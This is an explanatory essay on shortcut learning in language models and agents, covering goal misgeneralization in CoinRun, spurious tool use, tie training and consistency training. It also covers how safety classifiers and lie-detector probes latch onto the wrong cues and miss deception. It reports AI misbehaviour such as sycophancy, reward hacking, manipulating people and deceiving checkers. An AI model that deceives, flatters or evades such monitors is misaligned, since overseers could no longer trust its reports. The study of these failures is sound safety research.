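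This is strong evidence that the exceptions mattered. It also limits the case for scale, because pretraining helped the models learn from exceptions but could not replace them. RoBERTa Large held up only slightly better than the other models when the exceptions were removed.

Longer fine-tuning helped too. BERT's accuracy on questions from the same source as its fine-tuning data leveled off after about three passes through that data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped training at the first plateau would have missed the later gains on HANS.

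The paraphrase data had 247 exceptions, which Tu and colleagues think was too few for such a hard task. When they fine-tuned models directly on HANS examples, accuracy quickly reached 100%. On PAWS, accuracy reached only about 90%, even with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, compared with 9.2 in HANS) and have more complicated grammar. The number of exceptions a model needs therefore depends on how hard the intended rule is to learn.

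### Old failures cited against new models

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complains that researchers often cite the failures of old models as evidence about new ones. One of his examples is the 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to passages. The models they tested lacked modern pretraining, and later models scored much higher on the same 100-point scale.

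| Model | Year | Ordinary passages | Worst misleading sentence | Random misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years, the loss from the worst sentence fell from 42 points to 20, but 20 points is still a large loss.

Bowman also examined ten randomly chosen papers about pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. The choice of model can change the conclusion considerably. On one small test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while a later model, DeBERTa, scored 96%.

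He also warns against reading much into absolute scores on tests built from a model's mistakes, and GPT-4o's score on SpuriVerse came from such a test.

None of this shows that scale will remove shortcuts, and Bowman does not claim that it will. He sees no reason to believe that larger models will satisfactorily resolve biases about race and gender. His warning also applies to improvements, so if BERT's failures are poor evidence about a chat model released in 2026, the improvements from BERT to XLNet are poor evidence too.

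### The case that a fixed dataset is not enough

Some AI safety researchers argue that more data cannot fully solve the problem if the data leaves out a cause. The argument has four steps:

1. Training lowers the average error on a fixed collection, so a model will use any feature that helps it predict.
2. Some causes are missing from the input. Suppose sunshine leads people both to wear shorts and to buy ice cream, and the data records clothes and purchases but not the weather. Shorts then predict ice cream, but how well they do so depends on how sunny it was where the data came from.
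3. More data from the same mixture of places only measures the same average more precisely.
4. People will use the model to choose actions, and those actions create situations that were absent from the data.

Suppose 80% of people in shorts buy ice cream on sunny days and 10% do on dull days. If 75% of the records of people in shorts come from sunny days, the best estimate of the chance that someone in shorts buys ice cream is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 10% = 62.5%. In a duller town, where only 25% of such records come from sunny days, the best estimate is 27.5%. Adding that town's records would lower the overall average, but unless the records indicate the town, the model would still make the same prediction for both places.

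The error becomes more serious in the fourth step, where an ice-cream seller might ask the model how to increase sales and it might recommend giving away shorts. People would then be wearing shorts for a reason unrelated to the weather, so shorts would no longer correlate with ice-cream sales. Researchers call such a model causally confused. Those who make the argument accept that fine-tuning might correct this confusion, and they think the most important open question is whether it can.

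One reply from critics is that a language model's training text contains many explanations of causes, from everyday remarks to scientific papers. They argue that a model has to learn something about causes to predict this text well, much as people learn most of their science from books instead of experiments. But a model could learn to reproduce these explanations without using them in its other predictions.

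Another reply is that a neural network can infer a missing cause from other clues. If sunscreen sales also rise with ice-cream sales, the network could represent something like sunshine without weather data. Defenders of the argument answer that without experiments, or labels for where the data came from, the model can't identify which of several possible hidden causes is real.

Critics also suggest that large models will eventually rely on true causes, because one causal explanation can account for many correlations and would be more compact than storing each one. This is plausible but speculative, since it depends on what training favors. In the simplified case that LaBonte and Muthukumar analyzed, training favored the simple shortcut even though a more accurate rule was available.

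Finally, developers could keep training a model while people use it. That might correct the prediction for the dull town, but it might also replace old correlations with new ones. The training could be too slow if conditions changed suddenly, especially if the model's own actions caused the change.

For language models, the reply about other clues seems the strongest. Web text often contains place names, dates and local spellings, so a model may have enough information to tell the sunny town from the dull one. Where no such clue exists, the arithmetic holds at any scale. The argument is good support for the claim that more data can leave some errors in place, but it does not show how common those errors are.

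### When nearly every word is a clue

Both sides assume that people can tell which correlations are spurious. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strict view that, in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the right answer is spurious. A film review containing "amazing" is usually favorable, but a competent reader considers the whole sentence, which may say that the film was far from amazing. By this standard, in ideal data with two equally common labels, every word would appear equally often with each label.

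People who write or select examples rarely achieve this balance. Suppose that whenever a negative example contains "amazing", they discard it with probability *r* and replace it. Positive examples then make up 1/(2 − *r*) of those containing the word. If *r* is 0.2, the share is about 56%, and collecting more examples the same way will not bring it back to 50%.

A larger collection does make the imbalance easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues use a standard test:

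*z* = (*p* − 0.5) / √(0.25/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share and *n* is the number of times the word appears. They applied a version of this test to SNLI, with a strict threshold because they were testing 28,000 words. That threshold corresponds to a *z* of about 5, which a word with a share of 56% would reach after about 2,000 appearances. A great many words exceeded the threshold, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to", "there" and "near".

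These weak correlations also affected models. The researchers tested two fine-tuned models on sentence pairs in which one sentence was a single word and the other was blank. On average, the models gave a label 2.2 to 14.7 points more probability when the word was strongly associated with that label in the data than when it was not. Because the inputs were so unusual, this result is only weak evidence of how much these words matter in full sentences.

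Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, agrees that nearly every word correlates with some label, but argues that this alone doesn't show which correlations are harmful. His example is "the pizza was amazing", on a site where reviewers tend to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise there. But reviewers elsewhere may dislike pizza, whereas few people anywhere use "amazing" for bad food. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

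In a simplified version, half of the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and half of all reviews are positive. The chance that a pizza review is positive is (1 + α)/2, where α measures how strongly pizza is associated with positive reviews. If α is 0.6 on one site and −0.6 on another, that chance falls from 80% to 20%, and a model that learned to rely on the word "pizza" on the first site will do badly on the second.

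Balancing the foods (α = 0) removes this correlation, but "delicious" will still correlate with praise, as it should. That correlation would disappear only if reviewers wrote "wasn't delicious" as often as "was delicious". Even then, the word would matter, since replacing it with "disappointing" would reverse the verdict. Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the task has to specify which changes should not affect the answer. For instance, changing the actors' names in a film review should not change whether the review is favorable.

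Some features are harder to classify because they only sometimes affect the right answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that these are more common in language tasks than features that never affect it. For example, a model that always answers "contradicts" when it finds "not" is using a shortcut, but it would misread many sentences if it ignored the word.

This objection narrows the question about scale. Nobody can count all the shortcuts in a model, but researchers can measure whether a larger model changes its prediction less often when only the food in a review changes. Like the CounterAnimal results, Gardner and colleagues' formula gives a reason to doubt that more data alone will help.

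### Larger models and shortcuts in prompts

*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts whose worked examples contained shortcuts, using text classification and information extraction tasks. Larger models were more likely to use the shortcuts.

A likely reason is that larger models are better at following patterns in a prompt, including accidental ones. A prompt also has room for only a few examples, which may all fit both the shortcut and the intended rule, as happened with the stars and moons. A model that follows the shortcut in such cases has not ignored any evidence in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues' tests of Llama 2 are consistent with this explanation, since the larger models did worse on word overlap only when the prompt included worked examples.

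These results come from models that developers have since replaced. They concern what a model does with a prompt, so they are not evidence that larger models learn more shortcuts in pretraining.

### False facts learned from surnames

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about pretraining. The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the associated attribute, and otherwise the researchers picked it at random. They pretrained small language models on texts describing 10,000 of them and fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of that group.

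They also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As ρ rose, the models gave that answer less often when they should have, and they recalled less about the people they had been trained on. Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters showed the same decline. The abstract describes such errors as "immune to model scaling", but these results can't establish that for commercial chat models, which are much larger.

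The correlation also made false answers harder to detect. Common detectors rely on signs of uncertainty, such as the probabilities a model gives its words or its internal activations. If a model has learned that people with a certain surname usually come from Russia, it can give a Russian birthplace as confidently for someone who was not in its training data as for someone who was. The detectors worked much worse when ρ was high, including on an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained further on the invented facts.

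Wang and colleagues prove a related result for an idealized form of regression. In one region of the inputs, a feature correctly predicts a label of +1 or −1 99% of the time, so the average label has magnitude 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. As the training set grows, the model's confidence for new inputs in that region approaches a value of at least 0.98. A detector that flags only answers below a fixed confidence threshold under 0.98 will therefore miss the false ones. The model's confidence is reasonable on average, since 99% of such guesses are right, but it is a poor indicator of whether the model knows a fact about one particular person.

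The researchers then tested finished models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, on general-knowledge questions. They had no direct measure of spurious correlation, so they measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The models' answers were more confident and more consistent when this overlap was higher. For two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, most detectors did barely better than guessing when the overlap was highest.

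This part of the evidence is weaker, because names that often appear together are often really connected. The overlap may measure how familiar a topic is as much as how misleading it is. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of model size, because the models differ in training data and methods too.

### A single date in the fine-tuning data

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method. It leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a single date into every training text with a particular label, then inserted dates into all 25,000 test texts.

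| Model | Texts labeled 0 | Texts labeled 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Trained with dates in texts labeled 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Trained with dates in texts labeled 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The date determined about 98% or more of the answers. In training, it had never appeared with the other label, so the models had no exceptions to learn from. This result agrees with what Tu and colleagues found when they deleted the exceptions from MultiNLI.

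Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that larger models do not solve the problem, but their figures are mixed. In a second experiment, they altered only half of the texts with one label but added many more tokens to each altered text. They measured how much higher accuracy was on test texts with the added tokens than on texts without them. The table gives this difference, in percentage points, for film reviews.

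| Model | Parameters | Rank 1 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-xs | 22 million | 20.14 | 6.97 |
| OpenELM | 270 million | 18.51 | 1.70 |
| Arctic-embed-l | 335 million | 11.61 | 4.02 |
| OpenELM | 3 billion | 8.64 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Within each family, the larger model had the smaller difference. The claim that size does not help is based on a separate test of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model with a difference of 12.3 points. That result shows that a fairly large model can still have the problem, but one model from another family is not enough to establish a trend.

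The measure may also make large models look less reliant on the tokens than they are. If a model classifies 97% of clean reviews correctly, the tokens can't raise its accuracy by more than 3 points, even if it relies on them whenever they appear. A better test would put the tokens in reviews with the opposite label and count how many answers changed.

Longer training reduced the difference for the smallest model at rank 1 from 20.14 points after 500 steps to 5.27 after 30,000. The researchers stress that the effect did not disappear, but the large reduction resembles the gain from longer fine-tuning on HANS.

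Other fine-tuning experiments don't consistently show that larger models rely less on shortcuts. When Shaib and colleagues changed the sentence patterns, the largest OLMo-2 models lost about as much accuracy as the smallest. In one of Shuieh and colleagues' writing tasks, the planted pattern appeared in 90% of the training examples. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did better on this task than the 3-billion-parameter one with DPO (38.2% compared with 35.8%) but worse with SFT and KTO.

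### An experiment that could decide

The three positions are more compatible than they seem. Size can help a model learn from rare exceptions to a shortcut, as it did on HANS, but may not help when the data has no exceptions or leaves out the cause. The positions differ mainly on how often each situation occurs in the training of large models, and on whether later fine-tuning can correct the resulting shortcuts.

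To find out, researchers could plant correlations in a body of text and pretrain models on it that differ only in size. Some correlations would have exceptions in 5% of examples, others in 0.1%, and others in none. Some would depend on a cause that the text mentions, and others on a cause that it never reveals. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with more text and the same shares of exceptions, to separate the effect of data from the effect of size.

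*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test that would measure the result. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer, such as a person's surname when the text already states their birthplace. A sensitivity test makes a small change that should reverse the answer. Both are necessary, because a model that always gives the same answer would pass every invariance test. Specifying the changes in advance would also meet Eisenstein's demand that someone who knows the task decide what counts as spurious.

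If the case for scale is right, larger models should need a smaller share of exceptions, and their errors should approach zero wherever the text contains some exceptions and reveals the cause. If the argument about fixed datasets is right, models of every size should keep making errors where the text does not reveal the cause. The researchers could then fine-tune each model on a few corrected examples and check whether it also stopped using planted correlations that those examples did not cover. They could also put the same correlations in prompts, where Tang and colleagues' result suggests that larger models might do worse.

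Parts of this experiment have already been done. Tu and colleagues removed exceptions from fine-tuning data, but their largest models had only a few hundred million parameters. Wang and colleagues controlled a correlation in pretraining, but only in models with up to 1 billion parameters. They also tested GPT-5, released in 2025, but had no control over its training. These studies did not test any model released in 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment on one. Outside researchers could run the fine-tuning and prompt stages on models with public weights, but the pretraining stage would be very expensive at the size of a leading chat model.

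## What shortcuts mean for safety training and monitoring

Shortcuts can undermine AI safety work in two ways. A model may learn the wrong goal and pursue it competently. A safety classifier, which checks another model's behavior for lies or other misconduct, may also learn the wrong feature and miss what its developers wanted to catch.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play it, rewarding it only for collecting the coin. The levels varied widely during training, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but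 it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward on every training level, just as shape and position had sorted the stars and moons equally well. The agent did worse on the new levels than its score suggests. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a randomly placed coin, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

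Langosco and colleagues also let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, to test whether it was heading for the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall instead of the coin, while the part that chooses the agent's actions had learned to move right.

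An agent that gets stuck in a corner also scores badly, but it isn't pursuing a wrong goal. To separate the two failures, the researchers compare two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes. *p*_agt(τ) is the probability that something pursuing a goal would take that path, averaged over many possible goals, and *p*_dev(τ) is the probability that an arbitrary program without a goal would take it. Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low in the new setting but *p*_agt is higher than *p*_dev. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was 6.7% for a path from an agent that had memorized one route and then got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds, so for CoinRun the researchers had to judge the goal from behavior.

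The correlation does not have to be perfect. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

### How a wrong goal differs from reward hacking

In reward hacking, the reward is flawed, so unwanted behavior scores highly, as when a reward favored goblins in ChatGPT's answers. But the CoinRun reward was exactly what the researchers wanted. An agent that ran past the coin earned nothing, so it scored poorly on the new levels under the same reward used in training.

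The remedies also differ. Developers can correct a faulty reward, but no change to the reward for collecting the coin would have helped while the coin stayed at the end of every level. Varying the levels did help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and that agent learned to collect coins anywhere. Variation worked less well in a maze game, where the agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

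### A label that triggers a web search

Agents built on language models can learn similar rules. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could search the web or run Python code. Its training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematical problems, for which code is useful. In one version, every factual question began with a label that looked like a reference to a web index. The researchers then added the label to grade-school arithmetic problems. The agent searched the web for 40.1% of these problems with the label and 0.9% without it.

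The agent's accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so a developer who checked only the answers would hardly have noticed the difference. The effect of another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, was easier to notice because accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%. The agent still earned almost all its reward with the label, so this is a shortcut in choosing an action and not goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it.

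Labels suggesting code had no comparable effect on the mathematical problems. Yang and colleagues think shortcuts form only for tools that an agent has learned to use well. During training, the agent's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on mathematical ones. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only two tasks. The label's meaning also mattered, since code labels on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

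The researchers knew which decision to check, so they were able to largely remove the habit by subtracting half a point for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary.

### Training on ties

Developers of chat models often don't know which features accompany good answers in their data, so they can't break each correlation as the CoinRun researchers did. Tie training is meant to weaken a model's reliance on such features without developers having to identify them. It applies to training on pairs of better and worse answers, as in direct preference optimization. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) add pairs of equally good answers and label one answer in each pair "better" at random.

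Suppose the two answers in a tie differ only in length, and the model scores the longer one higher by *m*. The training error is log(1 + e^(−*m*)) if the longer answer is labeled better and log(1 + e^*m*) if it is labeled worse. The average of the two is 0.69 when *m* is 0 and 1.13 when *m* is 2, so training pushes *m* toward zero. Because the answers are equally good, quality contributes nothing to *m*, and reducing *m* doesn't require the model to give quality less weight.

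The theory covers a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features, as long as training changes the weights only slightly. With unlimited data, the changes θ satisfy

Σθ = (2/β)μ.

Here μ contains the average difference in each feature between preferred and rejected answers, Σ contains the average products of those differences, and β is a training setting. If preferred answers tend to be longer, length will generally get a weight of its own. Length can also get a weight through its correlation with quality. More data from the same source leaves μ and Σ unchanged, so it does not remove the weight. This agrees with the argument that causal confusion can persist however much of the same data a model gets.

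Under simple assumptions, ties reduce the combined size of the spurious weights to at most this fraction of what it was:

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²).

α is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, and λ and σ² measure how much the spurious features vary in the ordinary pairs and in the ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and σ² is five times λ, the fraction is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25), or 37.5%.

Moya and colleagues then tested a small neural network on artificial data. When they reversed the spurious correlation, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of a large enough training set, that figure rose to about 70%.

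They also trained Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion parameters, to choose between hotels. The right choice depended on features such as price, distance and rating. In training, irrelevant details such as lobby size and building age almost always pointed to the right hotel too.

| Correlation in the test | Ordinary pairs only | With ties added |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
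| Removed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The ties were added to the ordinary pairs, so the extra data might explain part of the gain. But when the irrelevant details differed little within each tie, accuracy on the reversed test rose only to 77%, which supports the theory. Oddly, the model trained with ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed. If it still gave a hotel some credit for a large lobby, the reversed test should have been harder. The tests may differ in difficulty, or the model may have learned to count a large lobby against a hotel.

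To make a useful tie, someone must judge that two answers are equally good. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a defender of the method accepts that it cannot take a model beyond the best available judgment of quality. It can remove a preference for answers that look good only at a glance, but not for bad answers that still look good after careful inspection. The theory also assumes that spurious features do not affect people's preferences. Raters who enjoy flattery would break that assumption by choosing the flattering answer instead of reporting a tie.

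Moya and colleagues have not tested the method on natural preference data, and they call building ties at scale an open problem. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) addresses part of that problem by choosing, from a fixed pool, the ties that most affect a model's reliance on spurious features.

### Consistency training and a user who was always right

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when a request is reworded or repeated. It usually uses the model's own outputs, so people don't have to write the right answers, but the model can still be consistently wrong.

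In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One of the faults was a shortcut toward sycophancy. In the fine-tuning data, users proposed answers to problems about greatest common divisors, and the answers were always right, so a model could respond correctly by checking the arithmetic or by agreeing with the user. In the tests, users proposed wrong answers.

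Consistency training reduced models' agreement with wrong answers in only 25% of 174 runs. One method trains a model's internal activations on a leading question to match those on a neutral question, which should reduce the influence of the user's opinion. Instead, it increased agreement with wrong answers by an average of 18.8 percentage points, probably because the models were already sycophantic and the behavior they learned to copy was often sycophantic too. Africa and Mani note that in earlier work, the same method reinforced good behavior in models that weren't sycophantic.

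Reward hacking, by contrast, decreased in 63% of runs. The fault that the paper calls "spurious correlations", in which the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review was associated with certain ratings, decreased in 50% of 173 runs, the rate expected by chance. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behavior that stays the same under different conditions, and that agreeing with the user is more stable than the varied tricks used in reward hacking. This does not clearly explain the restaurant review result, since a model could react to the word "ambiance" as consistently as it agrees with users.

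The effect of consistency training on sycophancy also depended on whether the model had already been trained to follow instructions. In Llama models without that training, agreement with wrong answers rose by 19.8 points on average, while in versions with it, agreement fell by 0.2 points. Consistency training can therefore entrench a learned shortcut, but most of the evidence comes from models not yet trained as assistants.

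### Which feature a safety classifier learns

Developers could use a classifier to detect sycophancy in a model, but the classifier might learn a shortcut as well. If every example of sycophancy in its training data involves a user who wants reassurance, it may learn to detect those users and miss sycophancy toward anyone else.

In 2026, AI safety researchers tested which of two features a classifier learns when both fit its training data equally well. In one case, they trained a classifier to distinguish Spanish text containing code from English text without code. When they then tested it on English text with code and Spanish text without code, it classified by language. The full experiment covered 663 pairs drawn from 37 text features, with each pair correlated in both directions, for a total of 1,326 tests. The classifiers were either fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language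 model, or probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input.

They then gave each feature a number, its feature strength, which works like a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicts the log-odds that the classifier will follow one feature over the other. With made-up strengths of 8 for language and 3 for code, the predicted odds of following language would be e⁵, or about 148 to 1. The researchers tested the method on pairs of features they had left out of the calculation. It correctly predicted which feature the classifier would follow in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

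A short calculation explains why one number works so well for probes. Suppose one feature moves the average activations by a vector **a** in one direction or the other, and a second feature moves them by **b**. In training, the two classes sit at **a** + **b** and −**a** − **b**, so the probe learns to measure position along **a** + **b**. A text in which the features disagree sits at **a** − **b**, and its score is

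(**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|².

The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further. Whether a person would consider that feature important makes no difference.

The strongest features included the language of the text and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. For example, a classifier trained on emotional falsehoods and unemotional truths later grouped a calm passage of absurd claims about ocean tides with the truths.

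Telling the model which feature to look for usually helped fine-tuned classifiers but hardly affected probes. Exaggerating the weaker feature, for instance by making every sentence an outrageous lie, also affected fine-tuned classifiers much more than probes. Adding training texts in which the two features disagreed led the classifier to use the intended feature in 69% of cases. This tended to fail where the difference in strength between the features was largest, especially for safety-related features such as lying, so adding a few exceptions may not be enough to fix a lie detector.

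Language models wrote most of the test passages, and the two features always occurred together in the training data, a stronger correlation than in most real data. The main model was also small and may have failed to distinguish some false claims from true ones, which would make lying look weaker than it would in a larger model. In tests with a 27-billion-parameter model, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, and naming the feature worked even for lying. But the probe rankings hardly changed across four other models with up to 32 billion parameters.

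AI tools did much of the coding, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher who wrote up the results thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

### Lie detectors tested on obedient answers

Researchers have built probes to detect when a language model lies, usually by training them on the model's activations during honest and dishonest answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on data unlike their training data. They collected 8,916 answers to factual questions from three language models, which responded first as ordinary assistants and then as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

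In the first test, every true answer came from the assistant and every false one from a character, so a probe could do well by recognizing the role-play instructions. In the second, the researchers placed both answers after the same role-play instructions. In the third, the false answer followed an instruction that the true answer broke. For example, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the probe had to rate 13 in round brackets as more truthful than 11 in square brackets.

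The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, meaning the chance that a probe rates a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one.

| What the probe learned from | Role-play | Role-play, same instructions | Wrong answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True statements after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
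| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.03 is far worse than guessing, and means that the probe almost always rated the obedient false answer as more truthful than the disobedient true one. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the tests for misleading cues, and seven scored below 0.5 when the wrong answer was the obedient one. The eighth did well on that test only because its scores tended to be reversed, and it failed another.

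The researchers trained the new probe partly on examples whose instructions called for a wrong answer, so following the instructions no longer indicated that an answer was true. Its perfect score on the third test is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove that cue. The 0.98 under shared role-play instructions is better evidence that the fix generalizes. But on another model, Gemma 4, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on every test for a particular cue and only 0.17 on role-play with shared instructions, so other misleading cues probably remain.

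These results depend partly on what counts as a lie. A model playing a flat-earther may not be lying in the ordinary sense, so a probe that doesn't flag role-play could be right. Von Klinski and colleagues count such answers as lies because they could still mislead a user. The objection about role-play is weaker for the arithmetic test, where 11 is simply wrong.

A high overall score can also hide weak performance on the cases that matter most. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector for a 70-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of 0.98. But only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive answers in the test came without an instruction to deceive, and versions of the detector scored between 0.53 and 0.72 on those. The overall score mostly reflected lies the model was told to tell, much as the pneumothorax detector's score mostly reflected patients who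 already had a drain.

Better training data can fix some of these failures. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that nearly perfect probes failed when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on varied styles had an average AUROC of about 0.98, even on styles they had not encountered. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception an organization is worried about, which would help only if the organization knew in advance which kinds to expect. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists negation, text probability, deceptive-sounding scenarios and style among the cues earlier probes have relied on.

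### The case for doubting the danger

A skeptic can point out that investigators did not trace the gravest incidents involving AI agents in 2026 to spurious correlations. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a case of a model manipulating real people to advance its aims. Von Klinski and colleagues cite this case as a reason to build lie detectors, but do not attribute it to a shortcut. An agent can also do great damage without relying on a spurious correlation, by gaming its score or pursuing an assigned task without regard for anything else.

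The evidence for wrong goals also comes mainly from small or constructed settings. Researchers put every coin at the end of the level, labeled every factual question and made lobby size predict the right hotel. Real training data is messier, and in CoinRun a few exceptions fixed most of the problem. People can also tell a chat model what its goal is, which was impossible with the CoinRun agent. "Run to the right" may be better described as a habit than a goal, in which case it is weak evidence about systems that make plans.

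The main reply is that a wrong goal of this kind produces no errors until conditions change. An agent that pursued the coin and one that just ran to the right would have behaved identically on the training levels, so good performance there could not have distinguished them. Incident records likewise include only correlations that have already failed. Investigators could also miss a shortcut unless they reran the agent with the suspected cue removed. If the agent is capable, the failure may be serious, because the agent will use all its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

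Some researchers worry most about models that learn to appear successful. In training, the best way to appear successful is usually to do the task well. That could change once a model has enough ability and freedom to deceive the people checking its work, and developers cannot safely recreate that situation in full beforehand.

This reply explains why a clean record is weak evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence that any current model has a hidden wrong goal. The same argument applies to any fault that nobody has observed. The argument is more persuasive when it leads to a test, such as moving the coin in CoinRun or creating a case where the obedient answer is wrong. Such tests have already exposed failures in lie detectors on a 70-billion-parameter model. Nobody has shown a wrong goal in a leading chat model as clearly as in CoinRun.
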